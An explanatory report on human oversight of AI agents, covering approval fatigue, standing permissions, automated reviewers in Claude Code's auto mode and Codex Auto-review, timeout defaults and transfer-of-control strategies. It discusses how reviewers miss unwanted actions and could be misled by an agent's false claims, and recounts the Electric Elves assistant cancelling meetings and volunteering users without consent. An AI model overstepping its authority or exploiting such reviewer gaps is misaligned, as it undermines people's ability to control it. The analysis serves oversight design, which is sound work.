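Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that poor review results more from how companies design and deploy agents than from careless users. To judge a request properly, a person needs to know the subject, follow the agent's plan and foresee the action's consequences. But current interfaces present a dense stream of text, and the person has to make these judgments while also trying to do their own work.

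Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". As the agent does more of the work, the person gets less practice and becomes less able to spot a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, arguing that automation leaves operators least prepared for the rare emergencies in which they matter most.

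Training agents on user approvals could make people review requests less carefully over time, even if nobody intends it. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals will produce agents that write more confident and skimmable requests, which people will then check even less.

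Much of this is plausible, but the evidence is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a very different task from supervising a coding agent. They present the feedback loop as a risk but don't show that it has happened in a product. The tester study covered only single sessions, so it can't show whether people lose skill over months.

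A closer source is *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite its finding that experienced developers take shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. But the study also found that developers do much of their oversight before and after the run, by configuring the agent and reviewing its work, and little during it. A developer who barely reads an approval prompt may therefore have already made sure that the agent can't reach the customer database, a precaution that approval rates don't measure.

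Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Some add deliberate effort at the moment of decision. For example, the developer could write down the discount rule before seeing the agent's proposal, so that the proposal doesn't influence the rule. Others reduce the number of decisions, for instance by letting an agent finish a unit of work and present all its changes together. Employers could also schedule breaks, have people regularly do the work without AI, and assign approvals to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick yes.

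Reviewers have time for extra effort only when requests are few. Spending one more minute on each of the liberal detector's 108 requests would take nearly two hours a day, compared with 16 minutes for the strict detector's requests. Breaks look less promising on Anthropic's figures, because even a break that fully restored a tired reviewer would only bring them back to stopping about 17% of dangerous commands.

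A more useful proposal is to bring the tester study's method into everyday work by planting known errors in the agent's output and seeing whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous commands would miss three planted ones in a row less than 1% of the time, so three misses are a strong sign that the reviews have become a formality. The drawback, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, is that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results against the reviewers.

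They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize. The data from Claude Code suggest that people are already adapting, but by turning the prompts off.

### Approving an action or being able to stop it

Anthropic puts less weight on approvals. According to *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (2026), its position is that policymakers should avoid rigid controls and concentrate on enabling people to intervene. On this view, users who approve 97% of prompts, or turn them off, can still be in control if they can see what an agent is doing and stop it.

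This works well for slow, visible and reversible work, which is most of what a coding agent does. If the checkout agent starts to build the wrong kind of discount, the developer can interrupt after ten minutes and lose only that work. It fails for the deletion script, which may finish in a second. Even with up to 30 seconds and a coloured box on the screen for each veto, the operators in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation let some wrong attacks go ahead.

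*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can't approve every action when agents carry out long chains of them. It calls for people to make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Developers can relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable.

For the developer's fleet, this could mean asking permission only before actions that nobody can undo. If these make up 0.8% of actions, as in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 1,000 actions a day would produce eight requests. The developer could spend three minutes on each, or 24 minutes a day.

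It is uncertain whether the developer would then catch much more than 17% of the dangerous ones, because the testers had to find one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The pilot results are somewhat encouraging, since those whose alarm sounded only for real failures looked at the gauges within five seconds and missed nothing. But most irreversible actions are legitimate, such as sending an email that a customer is waiting for, so even a well-chosen set of requests would consist mainly of ones the developer should approve.

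## Letting software answer most requests

The developer can avoid most permission requests by settling them in advance or by having software answer them. A user of a coding agent can write a rule that always allows certain commands, approve a whole plan at once, or turn on an automated reviewer.

### Standing permissions

A *standing permission* is a rule that lets a type of action run without a request. In Claude Code these are called allow rules, and they usually match the beginning of a command. A rule for the shop's test command could save the developer a click every few minutes.

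About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules by June 2026, and many of those rules are much broader. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command (a typed instruction that starts a program), and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. A rule for Python permits almost as much, because a Python program can delete files, send emails or start any other program. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these percentages are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. The share of active users who had in effect allowed everything is therefore either about a quarter or nearly half, which would be almost everyone who wrote a rule.

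Some OpenAI staff have the same habit. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's rule let Codex start another copy of itself with all checks turned off.

Narrow rules are safer, but they match a command's wording, not its effect. The test command runs whatever the project currently defines as its tests, so if an agent adds a step that resets a database, the old permission covers that step too. Rules that force a request can miss commands they were meant to catch. Anthropic's configuration guide warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push", which publishes code, doesn't match if the agent puts an option between the two words.

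### Approving a plan instead of each step

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and runs exploratory commands, then presents a plan. It normally can't edit the project until the user approves. The user can then send the plan back with changes, approve each edit by hand, or let the agent carry out the plan in auto mode, which replaces dozens of decisions with one.

However, the user approves the plan before anyone knows everything it will involve. A plan to fix the payment bug might include "remove duplicate payment records", which sounds harmless, but the agent might then find the duplicates in the live database. The developer would have approved the aim without seeing the command that deletes those records.

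Operators of robot teams also approve plans, but mostly ready-made ones. They call a "play", which is a stored template for a task. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes IMPACT, a system in which one operator directs aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. If the operator calls a play to watch a building from the air, the software recommends a vehicle based on travel time and fuel, and plans its route. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance* (2005), people supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag. They could use plays, steer the robots by hand, or do both. As the title indicates, this flexible interface improved results.

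A play means the same thing every time, so an operator who has called it before knows what they are approving. A coding agent usually writes a new plan for each task, so approval is a weaker safeguard. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes what may be the closest equivalent to a playbook, used at the healthcare company Garner Health. Engineers there gave their agents a standard sequence of research, checking and implementation, and the agents pause only when they need context they can't find. The developer could do something similar for routine jobs such as adding a payment method.

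### What Claude Code's auto mode reviews

In auto mode, a second model usually decides, instead of the user, whether to allow each action when the agent is about to take it. Anthropic has now extended auto mode from several subscription plans to all of them, as the default for interactive terminal sessions.

Claude Code first checks the action against the user's rules, which can forbid it, allow it or require the user's approval. It suspends very broad allow rules, such as those for Python, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the reviewer. If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without review, apart from a few protected files such as its settings. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, which is Claude Sonnet 5 by default.

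For the shop, Anthropic's documentation implies roughly the following:

| Action | What happens in auto mode |
|---|---|
| Edit the checkout code in the project folder | Runs without review |
| Run the tests under a narrow allow rule | Runs without review |
| Run the script that deletes inactive accounts | Goes to the reviewer, which should block it unless the developer asked for that deletion |
| Send the shop's passwords to an outside website | The reviewer should always block it |
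| Delete the developer's home folder | Skips the reviewer; Claude Code asks the developer in the terminal and refuses elsewhere |

The discount rule falls under the first row. The checkout agent could wrongly add two discounts together in an ordinary file edit, which the reviewer never examines. Auto mode also steers Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions, although Claude still asks if the user's instructions call for it. The developer gets fewer permission requests but probably more guesses. Telling the agents to ask before they choose a business rule should help reduce the guessing.

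When Claude Code itself calls the reviewer, it sends the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, except for simple lookups. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the results of its actions, because an agent might otherwise persuade the reviewer with a confident false claim, such as that the user had already agreed. In Anthropic's tests, including the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Also removing the user's messages reduced the misses further, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

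Leaving out the results makes some of the agent's actions harder to judge. If the developer writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job 417, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

For most destructive actions, the reviewer should check whether the developer asked for the action, not whether it is a good idea. "Tidy up the customer database" doesn't authorize the deletion script, and the reviewer should judge the script's contents as well as the command that starts it. "Delete all accounts that have been inactive for four years" does authorize it, even if the developer has forgotten that there is no backup.

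The developer can also impose a restriction in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've looked at it". The reviewer should then block every deployment until the developer lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the condition has been met. Unlike a written deny rule, though, this restriction is lost if Claude Code removes the message when shortening a long conversation to save space, because the reviewer looks for the restriction in the conversation each time.

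Sending company code or secrets to an outside destination is the only built-in category of action that no request can authorize. A user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organizations can add other prohibitions of this kind.

### What happens after a block

The reviewer works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that blocks the action if in doubt. If it blocks, the model reviews the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

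| | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 17% corresponds to about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In the later study with planted commands, auto mode missed 11%.

After a block, the agent learns why and should look for a safer way to reach the goal. It can also ask the user, who sees a notification and can allow a retry. A false alarm therefore usually takes a little of the agent's time and none of the user's. False alarms matter less here than in the earlier comparison of strict and liberal detectors, where each one interrupted a person. This is one argument for keeping only the first stage, which misses less.

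One reason not to use the first stage alone is that its mistaken blocks would send Claude Code back to asking the user much sooner. Auto mode pauses, and Claude Code asks the user again, if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. It resumes once the user approves an action. If all the actions were harmless, the first stage alone would reach twenty blocks after about 235 reviews, while both stages together would take about 5,000.

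Three blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. They suggest that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't, or that the reviewer lacks information about the shop's systems. Anthropic's documentation describes missing context as the usual cause, and the developer can supply it by listing the servers and services the shop trusts. When a run has nobody to ask, Claude Code refuses the action and the agent carries on.

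### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's equivalent runs Codex in a *sandbox*, which limits the files its commands can change and whether they can use the network. Codex works without asking inside the sandbox. It needs approval to go beyond those limits, and with Auto-review turned on, a second Codex agent answers most of those requests in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant".

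This comparison of the two systems is based on Anthropic's documentation from late 2026 and OpenAI's from the spring. OpenAI released a newer version of Auto-review in the summer, so some details may have changed.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, edits in the project folder, actions that match allow rules | Anything the sandbox and the user's rules permit |
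| Agent's explanations and results | Left out | Included, except for hidden reasoning |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in one turn |
| At the limit | Claude Code asks the user about further actions | Codex stops the turn |

The companies made opposite choices about how much to show the reviewer. OpenAI's reviewer could see where the number 417 came from and can look things up itself, though it rarely does, but it also sees the agent's account of why the action is fine. Trębacz and colleagues report that it refused the action in 90.3% of invented cases where an agent went too far. The two companies used different tests, so this doesn't show which design is better.

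In what they call an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use, agents took 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox.
- 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user.

Without Auto-review, all 720 would have interrupted someone, but the sandbox would still have spared users more than 90% of the decisions. A sandbox also keeps working when a model misjudges an action, whereas a reviewer's 99% approval rate doesn't show whether it approves the right requests. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox's boundary first, for instance by adding a scratch folder where the agent can write.

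### Which requests still reach a person

Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built a prototype that kept the person more involved. As Vorwerck describes it, the prototype sent each pending action to a small model. The model approved the routine ones, which made up about 90% of the total, and passed anything sensitive to a person through Slack, a workplace chat service. Zhou dropped the project when auto mode came out.

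At the same rate, 720 requests would have produced 72 messages, compared with the three questions that reached users in OpenAI's snapshot. Somebody at Nuro would have had to read those messages, and the planted-command study gives little reason to expect that they would have read them carefully. Still, a person had the chance to see every action that the model considered sensitive. In auto mode and Auto-review, the reviewer also decides the sensitive cases, and nobody is told if it wrongly approves one.

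Some of the people Vorwerck interviewed still check certain actions themselves. Zhou turns auto mode off when Claude reviews a colleague's code, so that he can read each comment before it goes out. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll company, checks every step by hand when working on live systems, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages. These are accounts from satisfied customers on Anthropic's own blog, so they can't show how well auto mode works in general. But the exceptions are sensible, because they all cover actions that affect other people or are hard to undo.

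In the aircraft teams of Scerri and colleagues, the small program that carried decisions around the team also had to work out whether to involve a person. Auto mode does this more crudely, by counting blocks. The count doesn't depend on whether the developer is free, knows the answer, or is holding up nineteen other agents.

The robot research also gives a reason not to treat the person's answer as final. *RIAACT* (Schurr, Marecki and Tambe, 2008) cites simulations of disaster response in which human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse, and concludes that a team can neither blindly accept nor blindly reject what people tell it. Similarly, when a user overrules a refusal in Auto-review, the agent may retry that exact action once, and the reviewer checks it again and can still refuse.

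### Whether auto mode prevents harm

The best evidence from real work is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, which makes them hard to compare. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and ten of each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 of the manual sessions and 417 of the auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes had done the same amount of harm. This could happen if auto mode sessions triggered more false alarms, which they may well do because Claude works about nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode and so has more time to do something that looks suspicious.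 The bias could also be in the opposite direction, in which case auto mode would be even safer than the percentages suggest.

The sessions also came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to assign the mode at random, instead of letting users choose it, and count harm across all sessions. Until then, the comparison mildly supports auto mode, and the study with planted commands is stronger evidence.

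### Errors that the agent and the reviewer share

A reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the agent. One reason to expect different mistakes is that the reviewer has no task to finish. Trębacz and colleagues point out that an agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat a request for approval as one more obstacle.

But the agent and the reviewer read the same instructions from the same user, and in auto mode both are Claude models. If the user's wording is vague, they can misread it in the same way. Anthropic's study of auto mode's misses suggests that this is the main problem. In most of them, the reviewer recognized that an action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, one user had written "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as consent to overwrite the code's stored history. The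 agent had presumably made the same assumption. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no wording that did more good than harm.

If agents and reviewers share such errors, a reviewer should miss more of the dangerous actions that agents really attempt than of those that researchers plant. The figures of 17% and 11% fit this prediction, but they come from different versions of the reviewer, and with only 52 real actions the gap could easily be chance. We also can't tell from these figures whether the cause is shared training or an instruction that would mislead anyone.

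Delegation can make a misreading harder to spot. When one agent starts another, its instruction replaces the user's message, so everything the second agent does appears to have the user's authority. In auto mode, the reviewer therefore checks the delegated task before the second agent starts. It also reviews the second agent's actions and adds a warning to that agent's final report if something looks wrong.

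Suppose all twenty of the developer's agents misread an instruction and attempt the same harmful action, and the reviewer misses 17% of such actions. If the reviewer judges each attempt independently, there is a 98% chance that at least one gets through, but about 17 blocks would alert the developer. If it reaches the same verdict every time, there is an 83% chance that it stops them all and a 17% chance that all twenty get through. When one success does all the damage, as with the inactive accounts, identical verdicts are safer. When each agent would damage a different project, the average damage is the same either way, but with identical verdicts the developer gets no warning if the actions get through.

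## What happens when nobody answers

Even with an automated reviewer, some requests still reach the developer, who doesn't always answer them. The agent usually can't tell whether the developer is busy with other requests, has gone home, or never saw the notification. Scerri and colleagues point out that an agent handing over a decision by email may not know whether the user has read it.

The default on timeout has to work in all of these cases. The agent can refuse the action, keep waiting, go ahead, go ahead in a way that someone can later undo, or ask somebody else.

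### What each default costs

The cost of a default depends on the reason for the silence:

| Default | Developer is busy | Developer is absent | Developer didn't see the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Drops an action that the developer might soon have approved | Protects the shop overnight, but the task may stay unfinished | Drops the action, and the developer may never learn of it |
| Wait | A short delay | A delay until morning for every agent that needs the answer | A delay with no obvious end |
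| Act | Takes the decision away from someone who was about to make it | Work continues, but nobody is there to catch a mistake | The developer has no chance to object |
| Act reversibly | A few minutes of work may need redoing | Other work builds on the guess overnight | A wrong guess stays until somebody notices it |
| Ask someone else | Two people may give different answers | Works well if a colleague knows the answer and has the authority | Interrupts a colleague when a reminder would have been enough |

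How long a request has gone unanswered is a clue to why. Suppose the fleet sends 100 requests and the developer answers 70 of them within ten minutes. Of the other 30 requests, 15 are waiting behind other questions, ten arrived after the developer went home, and the developer overlooked five. At ten minutes, the fleet only has to keep waiting to get answers to half of the open requests.

After an hour, the developer has answered 14 of the 15 requests that were waiting in the queue. Sixteen requests are still open, and 15 of them now need something else, such as a reminder or a colleague, so the default that was right after ten minutes no longer is.

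Refusing by default works for permission requests but not for clarification questions. If nobody approves the deletion script, the accounts stay where they are, and the developer can still delete them next week. But an agent that asks which discounts a customer can combine can't treat silence as a "no", so it has to leave the checkout page unfinished or guess. A setting that turns down every question is therefore almost the same as letting the agent guess, unless the agent has instructions to stop.

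Taking a reversible action is often a good compromise, but someone has to design it. Instead of deleting the accounts, the agent could lock them and schedule the deletion for thirty days later, which gives the developer time to object. That only helps if the developer checks the schedule before then, and someone who overlooked the question may overlook the schedule too.

### The five-minute limit in Electric Elves

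Scerri and colleagues tried two of these defaults in turn in the first version of Electric Elves. Each user in their research group had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch.

Friday learned from its user when to ask. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard learning program used these answers to build two decision trees, which are branching series of tests. One tree chose an action, and the other chose whether Friday should take it alone or leave the decision to the user.

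At first, Friday waited indefinitely for the user's answer. If the user didn't say whether they would attend a meeting, their colleagues gathered in the room anyway and wasted their time. The researchers therefore added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday acted alone. Performance improved, but once the system ran around the clock, it led to what Scerri and colleagues call "some dramatic failures". They describe four:

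| What Friday did | Why | Did the time limit cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a meeting with the division director | It generalized too broadly from its training examples | No |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The limit expired and forced a choice, which was wrong | Yes |
| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It followed a learned rule that ignored the nuisance to everyone else | No |
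| Volunteered its user for a presentation the user didn't want to give | It generalized from a few examples, then acted when the limit expired | Partly |

Two of the paper's three authors, Tambe and Pynadath, were the affected users in the three cases that name one.

The time limit was dangerous because it applied to the decisions that users wanted to make themselves, which the second tree had learned to hand over. When the limit expired, Friday made these decisions anyway, using rules that its users didn't trust for them. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on decisions it keeps and 60% of the time on those it hands over. Its overall record may look good, but every time the limit expires, it makes the kind of decision it gets right only 60% of the time.

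Scerri and colleagues concluded that Friday should have done something less drastic in both cases involving the time limit, such as a delay that gave its user more time to answer. But the repeated delays show that this remedy can also go wrong. Almost 50 five-minute delays add up to about four hours, and one long delay would have been much less trouble for the other people. A small step can be a poor default if the agent may repeat it without limit. The system that replaced the decision trees uses a mathematical model to plan several steps ahead, so it can take this kind of disruption into account.

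Some of these actions were also harder to undo than they looked. A user can withdraw from a presentation, for example, but doing so lets colleagues down. *Electric Elves* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) covers the project's lessons about social norms in offices as well as adjustable autonomy.

### Why the aircraft teams had milder fallbacks

In their 2004 aircraft work, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe set a separate fallback for each sign of possible trouble, to be used when no person answered. If nobody took a task, the team paused allocation of that task. If an aircraft had no task, the fallback was to do nothing. If a plan was overrunning, it continued.

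When its time limit ran out, Friday answered its own question. These fallbacks mostly leave the question open, so a commander who responds late can still cancel the plan or assign the task.

Mild fallbacks also suit aircraft that flag problems readily. Suppose 100 plans overrun, 90 of them only because of a headwind. If the team cancelled by default, it would abandon 90 sound plans to stop 10 bad ones.

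But doing nothing is safe only if the situation doesn't get worse on its own. A late aircraft keeps burning fuel, and a search task that nobody has taken may involve an injured person. Waiting in place until someone answers was a sensible default for a single robotaxi in San Francisco, but not for hundreds of them during a power cut.

Whether a software agent can safely wait for an answer depends on what is already running. If the deletion agent does nothing, the accounts are safe. But suppose the agent working on the payment bug discovers at 5 p.m. that the shop is charging one customer in fifty twice, and asks whether to switch off card payments. If the shop takes 100 orders an hour and nobody answers until 9 a.m., it will overcharge 32 customers. Switching off card payments would prevent this but might lose most of the night's sales.

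Both choices are drastic, so the developer should decide in advance what the agent may do in an emergency. For example, the developer might allow it to pause only the faulty payment method and then keep trying to reach someone.

### What current agents do

When Claude Code runs without a person at the keyboard, it denies any action that needs approval unless the developer has allowed that action in advance or connected something that can answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, this is the default in recent versions. A nightly job to tidy the customer database may therefore finish without deleting anything. The default is sound, but the developer should have the agent list the denied actions in its report.

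A stricter setting, dontAsk, denies everything that would otherwise prompt the user, so the session never waits for input. It also denies the tool Claude uses to ask clarifying questions. In this mode, the checkout agent would have to find the discount rule itself, guess, or leave that part of the work undone.

An automated reviewer can also fail to answer, for instance because its check times out. Claude Code then denies the action. When the review runs on the server, Claude Code can stop the turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

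The default changes when a company builds its own product on Claude and connects it to a person. Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input* explains that a request for approval or clarification "can stay pending indefinitely", with the agent paused until the company's software returns an answer. If the answer may take longer than the program can reasonably keep running, the software can save the session, exit, and resume later. LangGraph, a widely used framework for building agents, also saves its state and waits indefinitely, according to its maker, LangChain.

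A saved run uses hardly any computing power, so an endless wait is little burden on whoever runs the software, but it holds up the people and agents who need the result. A company can add a time limit and treat silence as a refusal, but it should tell the agent that nobody answered. In Anthropic's sample code, anything except a typed "y" counts as a refusal, and the agent receives a message that the user denied the action. If a timeout produced the same message, the agent might abandon an approach that the developer would have liked.

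The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, does distinguish a refusal from a missing decision. In the announcement of the current version, Model Context Protocol (2026) counts close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits, so its rules affect a lot of agents. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) allows three responses when a tool asks the user for information:

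- *Accept* means that the user submitted an answer or agreed to continue.
- *Decline* means that the user explicitly refused, and the tool might offer an alternative.
- *Cancel* means that the user dismissed the request without choosing, and the tool might ask again later.

A question counts as cancelled if the person presses Escape or if the browser page fails to load, so the tool can't distinguish someone who dismissed the question from someone who never saw it.

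The Model Context Protocol has no separate response for silence. Its *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires only that tools not rely on getting an answer. In the current version, a tool that needs information ends its reply by requesting it. The user's application collects the answer and resends the original request with the answer attached. If nobody answers, the application sends nothing, and the tool doesn't complete the action. A tool can suggest a default for a field, such as a time zone, but this only pre-fills the form, and somebody still has to submit it.

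The open-source agent OpenClaw lets its user choose what happens to commands that need approval when no interface is reachable. By default, OpenClaw denies them. The user can instead let it run only commands on an approved list, or all commands. The setting doesn't cover cases where a person receives the question but doesn't reply.

At least two coding agents go ahead with their plans if nobody answers within a set time. According to Cognition's *Interactive Planning*, the company's agent, Devin, waits thirty seconds by default for feedback on its plan and then proceeds. The user can change this in the settings or click a button to make Devin wait for approval. Google's agent, Jules, has a similar timer. If the user navigates away, Jules eventually approves its own plan, so there is "no need to babysit", according to *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*.

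Both timers apply to plans for writing code. Jules works on a copy of the project, so the user can usually discard a bad result and lose only that work. The same default would be reckless for a plan that includes running the deletion script on the live database.

Thirty seconds is also very short for someone with a fleet. In the simple queue described earlier, where answers take three minutes on average, about 46% of plans would go ahead before a developer who is busy half the time had opened them. At 80% load, the figure is 77%. The timer is reasonable for someone watching a single agent, but a developer with twenty should turn it off for any plan that matters. The company should also record which plans the timer approved, because these approvals don't show that the developer liked the plan.

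None of these defaults passes the question to a second person, so a company that wants that step has to build it. Anthropic's kit does let a company send a notification by Slack, email or phone while Claude is waiting for approval, which is an easy fix when the developer has overlooked the request.

### Approvals that arrive too late

An answer can also arrive after the situation has changed. Suppose the agent asks on Friday at 5 p.m. whether to delete 40,000 inactive accounts, and the developer approves on Monday at 9 a.m. Over the weekend, the owners of 30 of those accounts have logged in. If the script uses Friday's list, it deletes their accounts. If it searches again on Monday, it keeps them but also deletes accounts that reached four years of inactivity over the weekend, which the developer never approved.

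While one agent waits for an answer, others in the fleet may change a file it needs. If another agent edits that file every eight hours on average, at random times, there is an 88% chance that it is unchanged after an hour, but only a 14% chance after 16 hours. An approval to replace the file may therefore be fine after an hour but destroy another agent's work after 16.

Model Context Protocol recommends that the saved information a tool uses to resume a request expire after a short time. The tool should reject it if it has expired, belongs to a different user, or doesn't match the original request, including its main details. These checks are meant to stop attackers from reusing old requests, but they also prevent a "yes" to one deletion from authorizing a different one. They don't guarantee that an approval works only once, so a tool that makes payments has to enforce that separately. They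 also can't detect that 30 customers have come back, because the request is the same as before.

When a paused LangGraph run resumes, it repeats the whole step in which the agent asked its question, according to LangChain's 2025 documentation. Anything the step did before asking, such as sending an email, happens twice, so LangChain advises developers to put the question at the start of a step or in a step of its own.

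Repeating the step helps because the agent can count the accounts again, but LangGraph then applies the developer's old answer to the new version of the question. If the developer approved 40,000 deletions and the second count finds 45,000 accounts, that approval now covers all 45,000.

Claude Code is stricter about verdicts from its automated reviewer. If another program changes an action after the review, Claude Code can deny the action. If the user switches permission modes during a check, Claude Code discards any verdict it wouldn't have requested in the new mode. The same caution would be more valuable for people's answers, because these checks normally take seconds and a person can take a whole weekend to answer.

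A permission request can include the conditions under which the approval holds. The agent could ask to delete the 40,000 accounts on Friday's list, except any used since then, with the approval valid until noon on Monday. Just before running the script, the software would check both conditions. It could then leave out the 30 active accounts, or ask again if the approval had expired. These checks may not be worth the trouble for an easily reversible edit.

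Sometimes the answer comes after the default has taken effect. An agent that refused to run the script can still run it after a late "yes". If the agent went ahead, a late "no" helps only if someone can undo the action. An Electric Elves user who replied after six minutes could have found the meeting already cancelled.

Gulati and colleagues found in code-repair tasks that late answers to clarification questions are often still useful. An agent that guesses the discount rule after an hour should therefore leave its question open and mark the guess in the code, so that it can correct the rule when the developer replies. If it has also asked a colleague, the software should show each person the other's answer.

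## Planned sequences for passing a decision on

In a planned sequence, an agent might ask the developer, try a colleague after an hour and finally make a guess it can undo. Having a safe last step lets the agent first ask someone who may not answer. Scerri and colleagues proposed such plans, known as transfer-of-control strategies. Their theory also lets a designer calculate how long each step should last.

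### Why a single handover fails in a team

In the earlier one-step methods, an agent either decided alone or handed the decision to a person and waited. LookOut, Horvitz's calendar program, worked this way, and its calculations left out the chance that the user would never answer. That hardly mattered for LookOut, because a user who ignored a question about their own calendar delayed no one else.

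In Electric Elves, if a user didn't answer a question from their assistant, Friday, everyone else at a meeting could be left waiting. Letting Friday decide alone was no safer, because it might cancel a meeting that the user would have reached five minutes later.

The first version's five-minute limit combined the two choices, but it didn't fit how long people took to answer. According to Scerri and colleagues, users took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their workstation and an hour on a handheld computer. If answers arrive at a constant rate, a five-minute limit expires before 37% of workstation answers and 92% of handheld answers, so Friday would nearly always make the decision itself when users were away from their desks.

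### How to write a sequence down

Scerri and colleagues write a strategy as a row of letters. *H* means giving the decision to a person, *A* means giving it to the agent, and *D* means changing the arrangement with the rest of the team to gain time, for instance by delaying a meeting. A number in brackets is a time limit in minutes.

| Strategy | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The agent decides at once |
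| H | The agent asks the person and waits indefinitely |
| H(5)A | The agent asks, and decides alone if no answer comes within five minutes |
| H(5)DH(10)A | The agent asks, delays the meeting after five minutes, waits up to ten more, then decides |
| ADAH | The agent tries to decide, buys time, tries again, and finally asks the person |

The sequence ends as soon as somebody decides, so most of a long strategy may never run. The last strategy in the table is for an agent that may fail to reach a decision itself, perhaps because its computer is busy with something more urgent.

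An agent has to choose the whole sequence in advance, because the value of one step depends on the next. For example, delaying a meeting is pointless if nobody will use the extra time.

### What a sequence is worth

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate the expected value of each from four things:

- Decision quality, *Q*, is the average value of a decision by a particular person or agent, including the harm from mistakes. If the checkout agent's guess about the discount is right 60% of the time, and a right guess is worth 10 points and a wrong one nothing, its quality is 6.
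- Response probability, *p*(*t*), describes how likely an answer is at each moment after the agent asks.
- Wait cost, *W*(*t*), is the total loss from leaving the decision open until time *t*.
- Buying time has a price of its own, and it sets the wait cost back to an earlier, slower stage.

For the strategy H(*T*)A, where the agent asks and takes the decision back after *T* minutes, the expected value is

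∫₀ᵀ p(t) [Q_H − W(t)] dt + Pr(no answer by T) × [Q_A − W(T)]

For each moment at which the person might answer, the first part multiplies the chance of an answer then by the value of the person's decision minus the loss from waiting that long. The second part covers the case where the limit expires and the agent decides. A longer strategy adds one such part for each step.

### The best moment to take a decision back

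Suppose the developer hasn't answered yet and the agent is considering one more minute of waiting. If answers arrive at a constant rate of *λ* per minute, the extra minute brings an answer with a probability of about *λ*. That answer would be better than the agent's own decision by *Q*_H − *Q*_A. The minute also adds to the wait cost, at a rate of *W*′(*t*). The agent should therefore wait as long as the expected gain is larger than the added cost, and take the decision back when the two are equal:

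W′(T) = λ (Q_H − Q_A)

Setting the derivative of the full formula to zero gives the same rule. The rule gives the best moment only if the wait cost rises faster and faster, so that waiting is worthwhile at first but not later.

In an invented example, the developer's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. The developer answers at a rate of 0.05 per minute, or after 20 minutes on average, and the penalty for waiting *t* minutes is 0.005*t*². Each further minute adds 0.01*t* to the penalty and brings an expected gain of 0.05 × (10 − 6) = 0.2. These are equal at *t* = 20, so the agent should take the decision back after 20 minutes.

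| Time limit | Expected value | Chance that the agent decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| None allowed (act at once) | 6.00 | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 6.78 | 78% |
| 10 minutes | 7.21 | 61% |
| 20 minutes | 7.47 | 37% |
| 40 minutes | 7.08 | 14% |
| No limit | 6.00 | 0% |

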